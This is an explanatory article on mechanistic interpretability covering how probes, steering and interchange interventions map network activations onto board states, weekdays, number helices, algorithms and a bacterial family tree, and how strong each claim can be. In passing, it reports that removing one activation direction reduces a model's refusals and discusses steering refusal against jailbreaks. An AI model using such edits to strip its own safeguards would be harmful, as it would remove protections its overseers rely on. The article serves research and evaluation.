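# Mapping a neural network's internals onto outside structures, and testing whether the map is real

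## What is mapped, onto what, and what would count as a match

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior by examining the numbers inside it as it runs. These numbers mean little on their own, so researchers use a function, called a map, to relate them to something they already understand, such as the squares of a game board, the days of the week, the steps of an algorithm, English words, or the insides of a second network. Researchers use maps to find out what information a network holds, to monitor it, and to change how it behaves. A map can fit the numbers closely and still misdescribe the network, so much of the work goes into testing maps.

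### Activations and the tools for reading them

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a separate list for each token at every layer. An activation is the list at one layer and token position while the network processes an input.

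Almost all large language models are transformers, a design in which each token has a running total called the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes the stream as accumulating contributions from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and from multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. The hidden units of an MLP are its neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron adds one fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires.

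An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and some concepts correspond roughly to directions in that space. Refusal is a standard example. Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing one direction substantially reduced a model's refusals and adding it increased them, a result recounted in *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026).

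Researchers often use a probe to find such directions. A probe is a simple model, usually a weighted sum, trained on labeled data to predict a known quantity from activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate model that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. Researchers then have to work out what each feature represents. The method became popular because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than dimensions stores them in overlapping directions.

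An intervention, unlike a probe or an autoencoder, changes the network's activations in the middle of a run, and the researcher then looks at the output. Ablation removes a component or a direction. Steering adds a direction to push the output a chosen way. An interchange intervention runs the network on two inputs and replaces some of the activations from one run with the corresponding activations from the other.

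### Why a finding needs an outside frame

A network's own coordinates are a poor way to report what these tools find, because they can change without changing the network's output. For example, we can rotate the activation at some layer, or apply any other reversible function g to it, and alter the next layer so that it first undoes g. If f₁ is the part of the network that computes the activation and f₂ the part that uses it, the new parts are g ∘ f₁ and f₂ ∘ g⁻¹, where ∘ means "applied after". Together they give the same output as before for every input.

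*coordinate free interpretability theory*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, finds that few properties of a layer stay the same under every change of coordinates. One is the number of dimensions the layer actually passes on. For example, the information passed between two layers of 512 numbers might fit in a summary of only 22. Another is topology, such as whether the activations that lead to one result form a line or a circle. Sparsity is not preserved, because if any coordinates are allowed, someone can always choose ones in which the layer looks sparse.

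Learned dictionaries have part of the same problem. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note that if an autoencoder reconstructs activations well, so does a second one that reversibly mixes the dictionary's coordinates when encoding and undoes the mixing when decoding. For example, a dictionary with separate coordinates for speech and music can do no better than one whose coordinates blend the two. Preferring sparse solutions narrows the choice, but several sparse dictionaries can still score about equally.

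Real networks have less freedom than this. The nonlinear function in an MLP acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons does not in general leave an MLP of the same form, as commenters on the Alignment Forum essay pointed out. Later evidence supports the point. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders supply. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that silencing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity on each run of one Qwen model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) compared 23 open models at the same rise in loss and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons per token but a larger number, about twenty times as many in the largest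 Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects overlapping features in the residual stream, where many probes and steering vectors operate, but not among the neurons.

Even when a neuron has a single clear function, its index doesn't describe that function. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's behavior unchanged, so "neuron 2760 in layer 28" only gives a location. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe that neuron, from a Llama model, by its effect, which is to add the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Anyone can look for the same effect in another network, because tokens exist independently of any particular network.

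### Four kinds of outside structure

An outside structure is anything with a definition independent of the network's own coordinates. Researchers have used four broad kinds.

The oldest kind of map links a network's internals to facts about the world. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The position of the pieces in a game of Othello is a later, much-studied example.

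A network can also be mapped onto an algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes a + b and then adds c. A researcher runs it on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then copies the part of the activations that supposedly holds the partial sum, 9, from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, describe it as a score for a mapping and an algorithm together. When a network and an algorithm respond alike to matched interventions, the relation between them is called causal abstraction.

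Words can also serve as the outside structure. The natural language autoencoder, a method published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, has one component that turns an activation into a written description and another that rebuilds the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activation accurately, but it doesn't directly reward the description for being faithful. The descriptions have included, for example, a user's occupation when it could be guessed from the context.

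Finally, the outside structure can be another network. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) took the activation at "France" in one language model, rotated and rescaled it, and used it to replace the activation at "Germany" in a second model that was completing "The capital of Germany is". The second model answered "Paris". Across 20 pairs of models, the median success rate was 41%, compared with 55% when the second model received its own "France" activation and at most 2.2% for controls such as random rotations.

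### When activations contain a model of the world

Of the four kinds, facts about the world have the most careful definition of a match. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give it in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, and their running example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is a real living room. An observation function α, the camera, turns the room into an input in the space X. The network's first part f₁ turns the input into an activation in the space Z, and its second part f₂ turns the activation into motor commands in the space Y. The candidate world model M is the robot's state on a simplified floor plan. Two functions lead to M: φ takes the actual room to a place on the plan, and g takes the activation to a place on the plan. The activations contain the world model if

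φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

If the equation holds, photographing the room, running the first part of the network on the photo, and then applying the map g gives the same point on the floor plan as measuring the room directly. Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately, which Li and colleagues allow for. A network that satisfies it loosely may be mixing a world model with cruder rules of thumb.

The definition is trivial unless the map is simple. Without that restriction, anyone could choose an arbitrary g, call its outputs M, define φ as whatever function results, and claim to have found a world model. A sufficiently powerful g could also compute the robot's position from the raw camera image, so its success on activations would show only that the image contained the information and that f₁ preserved it. Li and colleagues therefore require g to come from a class of simple functions that the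 researcher fixes in advance, such as linear functions or the value of a single neuron. The function φ must also be simple. This is easy to specify for arithmetic, but for something like a reviewer's mood, the best available standard is a judgment a human labeler can make quickly, which Li and colleagues concede is vague.

A world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function can compute it directly from the input, meaning that no simple h on X satisfies h = g ∘ f₁. Raw counts of which words occur near each other already give a rough linear representation of gender and of which capital belongs to which country. Li and colleagues therefore hold that finding linear maps of geography inside language models, as Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark did in 2023, is not yet enough to show that the models learned them. In physics, a network that reads successive measurements of a single number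 can likewise appear to have discovered hidden dynamics that were already in its input, because Floris Takens proved that 2n + 1 such measurements are generally enough to reconstruct a system with n dimensions.

They add a matching condition on the output, that a world model is "emergent" only when no simple function of the output yields it. A sentiment classifier has to carry information about sentiment to do its job, so finding that information inside it is unsurprising. Good performance doesn't show whether a network has a world model. A lookup table of move sequences could predict every tic-tac-toe board perfectly, but few people would say it contains a model of the game.

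### Four claims of rising strength

A researcher whose map fits well can claim that the structure can be read from the activations, that it is there because of training, that the model uses it, or that no rival map explains the behavior as well. Each claim is stronger than the one before it and needs additional evidence.

Judea Pearl, a founder of modern causal inference, sorts questions into three levels. The first, association, is about whether A goes with B. The second, intervention, is about whether changing A changes B. The third, the counterfactual level, is about whether changing A would have changed B in a particular case. Evidence from one level does not support a claim at the next. Joshi and colleagues apply these levels to refusal.

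Reading off establishes an association. If h is an activation and y is whether the model refuses, the evidence is that the probability of refusal given h, p(y | h), differs from the overall probability p(y). A probe that predicts refusal well on new prompts provides this evidence. It supports the claim that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer might hold some other concept that drives both the activation and the refusal.

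To credit training, the researcher has to compare the trained network with something training did not shape. One comparison is Li and colleagues' condition on the input. Another replaces the network with a random function and asks whether an equally simple map can be found there. High-dimensional spaces are generous, and a linear map onto some modest outside structure will almost always exist. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues obtained high automatic interpretability scores from transformers with random weights, so a high score of that kind says nothing about what training did. (The claim is causal, but what varies is the training and not the activation.)

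A network can learn a structure that is decodable from its activations but that the rest of the network ignores. Li and colleagues give an example in which one half of the activation contains the world model and f₂ reads only the other half. Showing that the network uses a structure requires an intervention. When Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment neuron at zero, the model generated negative reviews, and when they fixed it at one, the model generated positive reviews. In Pearl's notation, the comparison is between p(y | do(h := h′)), the distribution of outputs when the researcher sets the activation to h′, and the ordinary p(y). For refusal, this kind of evidence can support the claim that "intervening here changes refusal under tested conditions", but it does not show that "this is the refusal mechanism" or predict what will happen with new jailbreaks. A steering direction may combine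 several concepts. A failed intervention is also ambiguous, because components at several layers of a transformer may read and rewrite the same information in the residual stream, so editing one layer can have no effect even when the model depends on that information.

Counterfactual questions concern a single case, such as what change to the activation would have made the model refuse a prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Part of this difficulty disappears for networks, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one change, which nobody can do with a patient or an economy. Counterfactuals about concepts remain hard, because "had the model not taken the request to be harmful" corresponds to a definite edit only if the map from concept to activation is already right.

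Evidence identifies an answer, in the statistician's sense, if no other answer fits it equally well. This is a separate requirement from moving up Pearl's levels. If patching a set of components changes the output, that set is sufficient to shift behavior, but other pathways may be equally sufficient. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. For a language model, the equivalent of the magnet might be a set of texts that vary in sentiment but not in topic. How unique the answer must be depends on the researcher's purpose. According to Joshi and colleagues, steering may need only the right subspace, whereas editing a stored fact needs the individual elements.

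In a pilot study of 50 papers and 186 claims, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half the claims could be read more strongly than the evidence allowed, largely because of verbs such as "encodes". The figure depends on how annotators assigned verbs to Pearl's levels, and it counts possible overstatements, not false results.

### The assumptions papers leave out

Identification always rests on assumptions, so a reader must know them to judge a causal claim. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists the usual ones by method. Swapping activations requires assuming that the change does not activate a dormant parallel pathway. Interpreting a sparse autoencoder's features as the network's own requires assuming that its dictionary is more than an arbitrary choice of axes. Patrick Leask and colleagues challenged that assumption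 in 2025 when they found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one. Searching for an algorithm inside a network requires assuming that the search finds real correspondences rather than statistical accidents.

Lin and Liu then audited ten papers for such statements, including several of the field's best-known works. None had a section on identification assumptions; six discussed them in part and four not at all. Five used a validation score, such as the size of an ablation effect, in place of an argument about identification, and three more did so partly. The other two, which kept validation and identification separate, were both critiques of existing methods.

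One person coded those ten papers, and Lin and Liu chose them deliberately, so the counts can't be generalized to the field. A follow-up with two coders and 30 papers again found no dedicated section, but the coders read only titles, abstracts and similar details, which would rarely reveal one. They counted between 19 and 26 papers that substituted a score for an argument, depending on how disagreements were settled. A missing section also matters less if the assumptions appear elsewhere in the text. The full-text audit provides stronger evidence, since authors reported that an intervention worked but seldom explained why that result supported their account over others. Lin and Liu propose a remedy from econometrics, in which authors say whether their claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what changes if the assumptions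 fail.

### Structures with no human name

A researcher must first choose an outside structure, and people choose structures they can describe. Pierucci and colleagues object that this biases the whole approach. Let M now stand for everything a model represents and uses, and let H be the subset of M that human concepts can adequately express. They call the representations in the remainder, M \ H, xeno-representations. Probes need labels and steering vectors need contrasts that somebody thought of, so these methods sample H and return familiar concepts regardless of what else M contains.

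Their formal argument is that finite descriptions can be put in a numbered list, but the ways of dividing an infinite space of activations into two groups cannot, so most divisions have no description. This proves less than it seems to, because actual networks store numbers to finite precision, so every division has a description, though it may be very long. Most of the divisions are also arbitrary and play no part in the network's computation. The argument shows that nameless structure is possible, but whether trained networks contain it is an empirical question, as Pierucci and colleagues accept.

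They also imagine a more worrying case that needs no exotic mathematics, in which one feature responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that reverses a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a program's result. A probe for "violated expectation" might score well on this feature. The label would be roughly right, but readers who relied on it would miss whatever more specific thing the feature tracks.

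They propose separating the identification of a structure from its interpretation. Researchers can record which inputs activate the structure, what intervening on it does, and how it relates to other structures, and name it later. Those records still describe the structure in outside terms, so the objection does not make the network's private coordinates usable for reporting findings. The rotation in *Plato's Key* also maps directions between two models without naming them, though people chose the facts used to fit it. The objection does rule out inferring from a map's fit that the activations contain nothing beyond what it captures.

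### The order of work

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, cites two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behavior. A third study found that both were partly correct but couldn't be compared because their methods differed. Mapping work therefore starts with a written claim that specifies the outside structure, the layer, the inputs, how simple the map is, and which of the four strengths is claimed.

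The researcher next fits the map on one portion of the data and scores it on held-out data, meaning examples or whole concepts not used in the fitting. They then need to compare the score with simple baselines, such as the same probe applied to the input, and with a null model, which is a version of the network, data or map that lacks the claimed structure. If the map fits an untrained network just as well, the researcher can drop it before spending effort on interventions.

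If the map passes the earlier tests, it should predict something about the held-out data. The researcher intervenes only after checking this, and first writes down which outputs should change and which way, and prepares matched random directions to show the effect of disruption alone. Pierucci and colleagues advise running this test on data separate from the data that suggested the structure, since a search over many structures and many outcomes will always turn up something striking. Finally, the researcher tries to break the result by building a map known to be wrong, fitting it with the same procedure and the same freedom, and checking whether it also passes.

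## Reading facts about the world from activations

Researchers usually map activations to facts about the world with a probe. Fitting one involves several decisions, and a poor decision can hide real structure or make trivial structure look impressive.

### How to fit a probe

The researcher starts with a quantity and an encoding, which is a way of writing the quantity as numbers or labels. For example, the labels for a square in a two-player game can be "black", "white" and "empty", or "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the square belongs to the player about to move. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one encoding into the other, but a simple probe may succeed with only one of them.

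Researchers often fit a separate probe at every layer, because early layers may not have computed the quantity of interest yet and late ones may have overwritten it.

The researcher then decides what class of function the probe may be. For numerical quantities, the standard linear choice is ridge regression. Put the activations for n examples in the rows of a matrix H and the known quantities in the rows of a matrix Y, and subtract each column's average. Ridge regression finds the weights W that minimize

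‖Y − HW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the squared prediction error, the second penalizes large weights, and the positive number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

W = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹HᵀY,

where I is the identity matrix. The penalty matters most when there are fewer examples than dimensions. With 2,000 examples of 4,096 numbers each, an unpenalized linear map can generally fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. Researchers try several values of λ and keep the one that predicts best on data outside the fit. When the quantity is a label, a linear probe instead computes one weighted sum per label and converts the sums into probabilities.

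A linear probe is a good choice partly because it can compute little by itself. The network's later layers also begin by taking weighted sums, so they can easily use the information it reads. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, add that a linear readout of the residual stream splits into one contribution per earlier component, so researchers can trace where the information came from. A nonlinear probe, typically a small MLP, can find information that no weighted sum reveals, but it may also compute the quantity itself. Comparing it with the same probe on a network with random weights is therefore especially important.

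Finally, the researcher chooses a score and splits the data into training and test sets in a way that suits the claim being tested. Positions from the same game share many moves, so holding out whole games is a harder test than holding out random positions. For numbers, a common score is R², which is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error from always predicting the average. For labels, the score is often accuracy, which is hard to interpret without knowing how common each label is. On the boards in the next example, a probe that always predicted "empty" would be right about 53% of the time.

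### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A new disc flips every opposing disc caught in a line between it and another disc of the same color, and every move must flip at least one disc. Because a disc can change color many times after it is placed, working out the current board from a list of moves requires tracking the flips.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on such lists to predict the next move, with each of the 60 playable squares as a token. The network wasn't given the rules, a picture of the board, or any indication that C4 is next to B4. After training on 20 million games of random legal play, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorized games can't explain this, because another copy, trained without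 any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on games it had never seen.

Li and colleagues then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The error of linear probes never fell below 20%, not much better than the 27% to 29% they reached on a network with random weights. A two-layer MLP probe had an error of 1.7% at the seventh layer, compared with 26.2% on the random network. The MLP was not working out the board by itself, because on the random network it barely improved on a linear probe. They concluded that the network held a representation of the board and that it was "nonlinear in an essential way".

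To find out whether the network used the representation, they edited it. They picked a square, say a white disc at E6, and adjusted the activation by gradient descent until the probe reported a black disc there. In symbols, with x the activation, p(x) the probe's output, B′ the desired board, L the probe's prediction error and α a step size, each step was

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x.

Because editing a single layer was unlikely to work, the researchers repeated the edit at each layer from a chosen starting point to the last. If the altered board had N legal moves, they compared the network's top N predictions with those moves, counting both missing and wrong ones. Over 1,000 cases, the edits cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, with boards that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No such boards appeared in training, so the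 new predictions could not have come from a stored list of familiar positions.

Nanda and colleagues later overturned the conclusion about nonlinearity. They used the same network but labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, instead of by color. Linear probes for these "mine" and "yours" labels reached 99.6% accuracy, while linear probes for black and white again reached only about 75%.

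Let s be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black when s × t = 1 and white when s × t = −1. No weighted sum of s and t equals their product, so a linear probe for color fails even when both numbers are easy to read. An MLP can compute the product, which is why the nonlinear probe succeeded. The 75% score was also less impressive than it seemed, since *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calculates that someone could score higher from the placements alone, ignoring every flip.

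The new encoding also made the board simpler to edit. Adding the "mine" direction to the activation at each layer changed a disc's owner and left an average of 0.10 errors, slightly fewer than with gradient descent. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left an average of 0.02 errors.

So a failed probe can mean that the network lacks the structure or that the researcher chose the wrong encoding for it. In Othello, whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player moving and which to the opponent, not on which are black or white, though a spectator would naturally label them by color. Nanda and colleagues describe the mistake of probing for color as "projecting our preconceptions". They also doubt that "linear" has a meaning apart from the chosen encoding. Suppose a network that computes gravity has a neuron whose activation equals the square of a distance. The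 neuron represents squared distance linearly and distance nonlinearly, and the formula for gravity uses the square. Researchers should therefore try encodings suited to the network's task before concluding that it lacks some structure, and confirm the best one on fresh data.

### What later work on Othello added

Later studies have supported the finding that the network represents the board linearly. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found this representation even in a one-layer version of the network. In 2025, researchers tested several families of language model and reported considerably stronger evidence for a board representation than earlier work had.

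It is less clear how much of the network's play depends on its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the probes got the whole board right with the earliest layer at which the network's move predictions were right. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common toward the end. Editing the board representation still worked in the second half of the game, cutting errors from 1.988 to 0.112. They suspect that the network has several mechanisms, some of which don't need the full board.

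Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for the neurons that turn the board state into moves. They fitted a small decision tree to each neuron, with the board state as input, and found that 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 closely followed short rules, such as firing when a certain diagonal makes a certain move legal. They then silenced the neurons tied to one pattern that makes a move legal. Excluding squares near the center, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 8% of the positions where a different pattern made it legal. The effect is specific to the pattern, but the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in most positions, so other neurons must contribute.

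In 2026, research moved from single boards to the rules of the game. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained networks on a mixture of Othello variants, then used a probe fitted on one variant to edit the network's representation of the board in another. These edits worked nearly as well as edits made with a probe fitted on that second variant, even where the two probes' directions were only moderately similar. The angle between two probe directions is therefore a poor guide to whether they have the same effect when used for editing.

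Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, studied three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, playing where nothing flips, and making a move that would be legal only for the opponent. Linear probes on layer 5 could separate legal moves from illegal ones and tell the three kinds apart. A second detector used no labels of illegal moves. It measured how far the activation traveled from one move to the next, compared these distances with those in legal games, and flagged a move if the steps from then on became unusually short relative to the steps before. Given one illegal and one legal move, this detector ranked the illegal one higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the features of a sparse autoencoder raised this to about 75%. The scores of legal and illegal moves overlap heavily. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests for future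 work.

Vafa and colleagues found that an Othello-GPT trained on games between expert players could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another, even though both openings led to the same board. Replacing a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid. The original study had already reported an error of 9.4% for the best nonlinear probe on the network trained on expert games, and the network's top move was illegal 5.17% of the time. That network was trained on about 140,000 games, compared with 20 million for the one trained on random games. A board map established for one trained network can't be assumed to hold for another with the same design.

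### Circles for days

Some quantities have a shape that one direction can't capture. A line from Monday to Sunday would put Sunday and the following Monday at opposite ends. Researchers have reported circles for weekdays, helices for numbers, and fractal-like patterns for a network's probabilities over hidden states.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for whether a feature needs several dimensions. The paper calls a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift divides it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. A feature combining latitude and longitude might fail the test because the two can vary independently, and a feature for dog breeds might fail because each breed could have its own direction, with only one active at a time.

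Engels and colleagues looked for irreducible features in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping sparse autoencoder dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions. They rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which points vary most. In one group, the days of the week formed a circle in calendar order, and in another, the months did. The search used no information about the calendar, so the order is evidence about how the models represent days and months. They also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions that require counting forward through the days or months.

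A researcher who already suspects that a model arranges the days of the week in a circle can number the days d = 0 to 6 and train a linear probe to predict cos(2πd/7) and sin(2πd/7), the coordinates of each day on the circle. A good fit proves very little by itself, because a linear map can generally send seven average activations to any seven positions, in any order. Testing the probe on new prompts about the same days hardly helps, since their activations land near the same averages. The researcher can test for the circle by leaving a whole day out of the fit and predicting its position, or by checking how the activations are arranged before fitting anything.

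In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) made the second kind of check. They averaged the activations for each weekday and confirmed that the shortest closed route through the seven averages visits the days in calendar order. Seven points allow 360 closed routes, so a random arrangement would rarely pass. They then joined the averages with a periodic cubic spline, a smooth closed curve that goes through each point.

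The spline fills the gaps between days whether or not the network represents anything there. Engels and colleagues noticed that phrases like "early morning" move a day's activation toward the previous day, and suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. Gupta and colleagues tested this with clock times in Llama 3.1 8B. The times moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as phrases like "very rainy" did, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. When they pushed a day's activation halfway along the curve toward the next day, the model's predicted hour for a train changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push off the curve, along the difference between "late" and "early", changed it by one to two hours.

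When a sentence was ambiguous between two days, the activation moved toward the center of the circle but stayed in line with one of the days, so ambiguous sentences don't fill the gaps between days either. The arrangement looks like seven spokes. Moving an activation around the curve at an early layer also changed the output little near each day and rapidly in between. Part of that pattern arises because the weekday words are separate tokens, and Gupta and colleagues caution that a continuous concept such as color may behave differently. For weekdays, at least, the order around the circle is well supported, but the curve between the points is mostly a product of the fitting.

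### A helix for numbers

Numbers grow steadily, but they also have repeating properties, such as the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the two in what they call a generalized helix. Their map runs in the opposite direction from a probe, starting with a number a and predicting the activation:

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/Tₖ), sin(2πa/Tₖ)].

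Here C is a matrix of fitted weights. The first entry in the brackets gives a straight line, and each cosine and sine pair traces a circle once every T numbers.

To choose the periods, they ran GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, on the numbers from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the activations repeat at each interval. The transform showed peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. They added 100 because it was also strong and because people write numbers in base 10, so they chose this period partly because of what they expected to find. To find C, they reduced the activations to 100 dimensions with PCA, fitted the weights by linear regression, and converted the result back to the full space.

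The researchers tested the helix on addition. They gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced the activation at that number with the helix's prediction for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the score of the correct sum by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. A PCA summary with as many dimensions as the helix had terms raised it by 6.13. A polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09, which shows that a flexible formula isn't enough. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no causal effect.

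However, the helix did worse than the PCA summary on integer division, on solving x − a = 0, and on multiplying by 1.5, where it scored 5.16 and PCA scored 6.65. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the activations may contain further structure that the model uses for these tasks.

### The tree of life in Evo 2

A family tree of species is a more complicated shape than a circle or a helix. The Arc Institute trained the model Evo 2 on DNA from all domains of life to predict the next letter of a sequence. In *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2*, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, compared the model's activations with the known relationships among more than 2,400 species of bacteria. Their outside structure was a published tree in which the distance between two species is the total length of the branches connecting them. Those lengths reflect mutations in 120 genes.

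Goodfire sampled random stretches of 4,000 letters from each genome, covering about 5% of it, rather than comparing the same gene across species. Similar DNA produces similar activations in almost any model, so that comparison would have proved little. Goodfire took activations from layer 24 of 32, where probes for taxonomic groups had worked best, and averaged them over the second half of each stretch to get one point per species.

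Goodfire measured distance between these points in two ways, one of which follows the curved surface on which the points seem to lie. For this measure, they linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbors, the smallest number that left no species cut off, and added up the angles along the shortest path through the links. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), an independent attempt to reproduce the result, reports that these path lengths had a correlation of 0.78 with distances on the tree.

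The other method looks for a flat subspace where distances can be measured without paths. A linear map W reduces each species' point x to ten numbers, z = W(x − b), where b is a fitted offset. The predicted distance between two species is the angle between their z vectors, multiplied by a constant. Training adjusts W to match predicted distances to those in the tree, with a small extra loss term for the error in reconstructing x from z. The correlation between predicted and tree distances was 0.98, and the subspace held about 70% of the variation among the species' points.

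The correlation of 0.98 was measured on species used in the fitting. When Goodfire held out whole branches of the tree, about 20 at a time, the correlation was about 0.9. When they held out species without regard to branches, performance matched the training figure, presumably because most test species had close relatives in the training data. The 0.9 is therefore the better estimate for unfamiliar groups of bacteria.

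A small team did the reproduction in four and a half days with one graphics processor. They followed the published method on 2,458 species and got a correlation of 0.504 for the flat subspace and 0.379 along the curved surface. Plain similarity between activations, without a graph or a fitted subspace, gave 0.105, compared with Goodfire's 0.80. They still saw some clustering by taxonomic class and consider the basic finding reproduced.

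They think the gap most likely comes from how the data were chosen and processed. They took their species from three files of Evo 2's training data, which may cover the tree unevenly, while Goodfire didn't say how it chose its species. Uneven coverage would also make the neighbor graph unreliable where species are sparse. Goodfire's 0.98 and their own figure are both training figures, so the gap can't be explained, as they believed, by Goodfire's figure coming from held-out branches. The amount of DNA sampled may also matter. They describe taking about 5% of each genome but also mention five samples per genome, and five stretches of 4,000 letters would be under 1% of a typical bacterial genome. Averages over so little DNA would be noisy. The strength of the correlation remains unsettled until someone repeats the work with Goodfire's list of species.

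Even if Goodfire's numbers are right, the model may not represent who descended from whom. Random sampling stops it from matching the same gene in two species, but doesn't remove properties that run through a whole genome, such as GC content (the share of letters that are G or C) and how often each short combination of letters appears. Related bacteria tend to be alike in these respects, so a model that tracked only these properties would still place relatives close together. A stricter test would build a tree from the activations and compare its branching with the accepted tree, since a list of distances is a poor summary of a tree.

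Goodfire's own results give this some support. A standard machine learning model given only the genome-wide frequencies of combinations of up to four DNA letters predicted positions in the flat subspace with a correlation of about 0.9. Goodfire takes this as a sign that Evo 2 recognizes a species by the "style" of its DNA, much as a language model can pick up an author's style, and notes that evolution produces these frequencies. That account is reasonable, but it claims less than saying the model represents the tree. Letter frequencies are simple to compute from the input, so they would not count as a learned world model under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition.

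*What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (Civale, Bagdanov and Magi, 2026) shows how well such frequencies can perform. It compares activations from five DNA models with counts of six-letter combinations on 57 classification tasks, such as recognizing the sequences that switch genes on. The counts beat a smaller Evo 2, with one billion parameters, on 52 tasks. Adding that model's activations to the counts improved results on only eight tasks and lowered the average score. Adding activations from another model, NTv3, improved results on 46, so some DNA models offer more than letter counts. None of the tasks involved family trees, and Goodfire's procedure used averages over many stretches of DNA, so the result doesn't transfer directly. The missing comparison would fit the same ten-dimensional subspace to the letter frequencies alone, hold out the same branches, and measure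 how close the correlation comes to 0.9.

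## Matching activations to the steps of an algorithm

A probe shows what information the activations hold, but not what the network does with it. To explain a network's behavior, researchers propose an algorithm and test whether parts of the network carry out the algorithm's steps.

### From a hypothesis to a test

The researcher first writes the algorithm as a small graph. Each node is a variable, with arrows running into it from the variables that determine its value. For a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, an introduction from the Stanford AI Lab uses a graph with a partial sum S₁ = x + y, a variable w that holds z, and the output S₁ + w. The network has three hidden neurons, L1, L2 and L3. The hypothesis pairs S₁ with L3 and w with L1, and L2 has no role in it.

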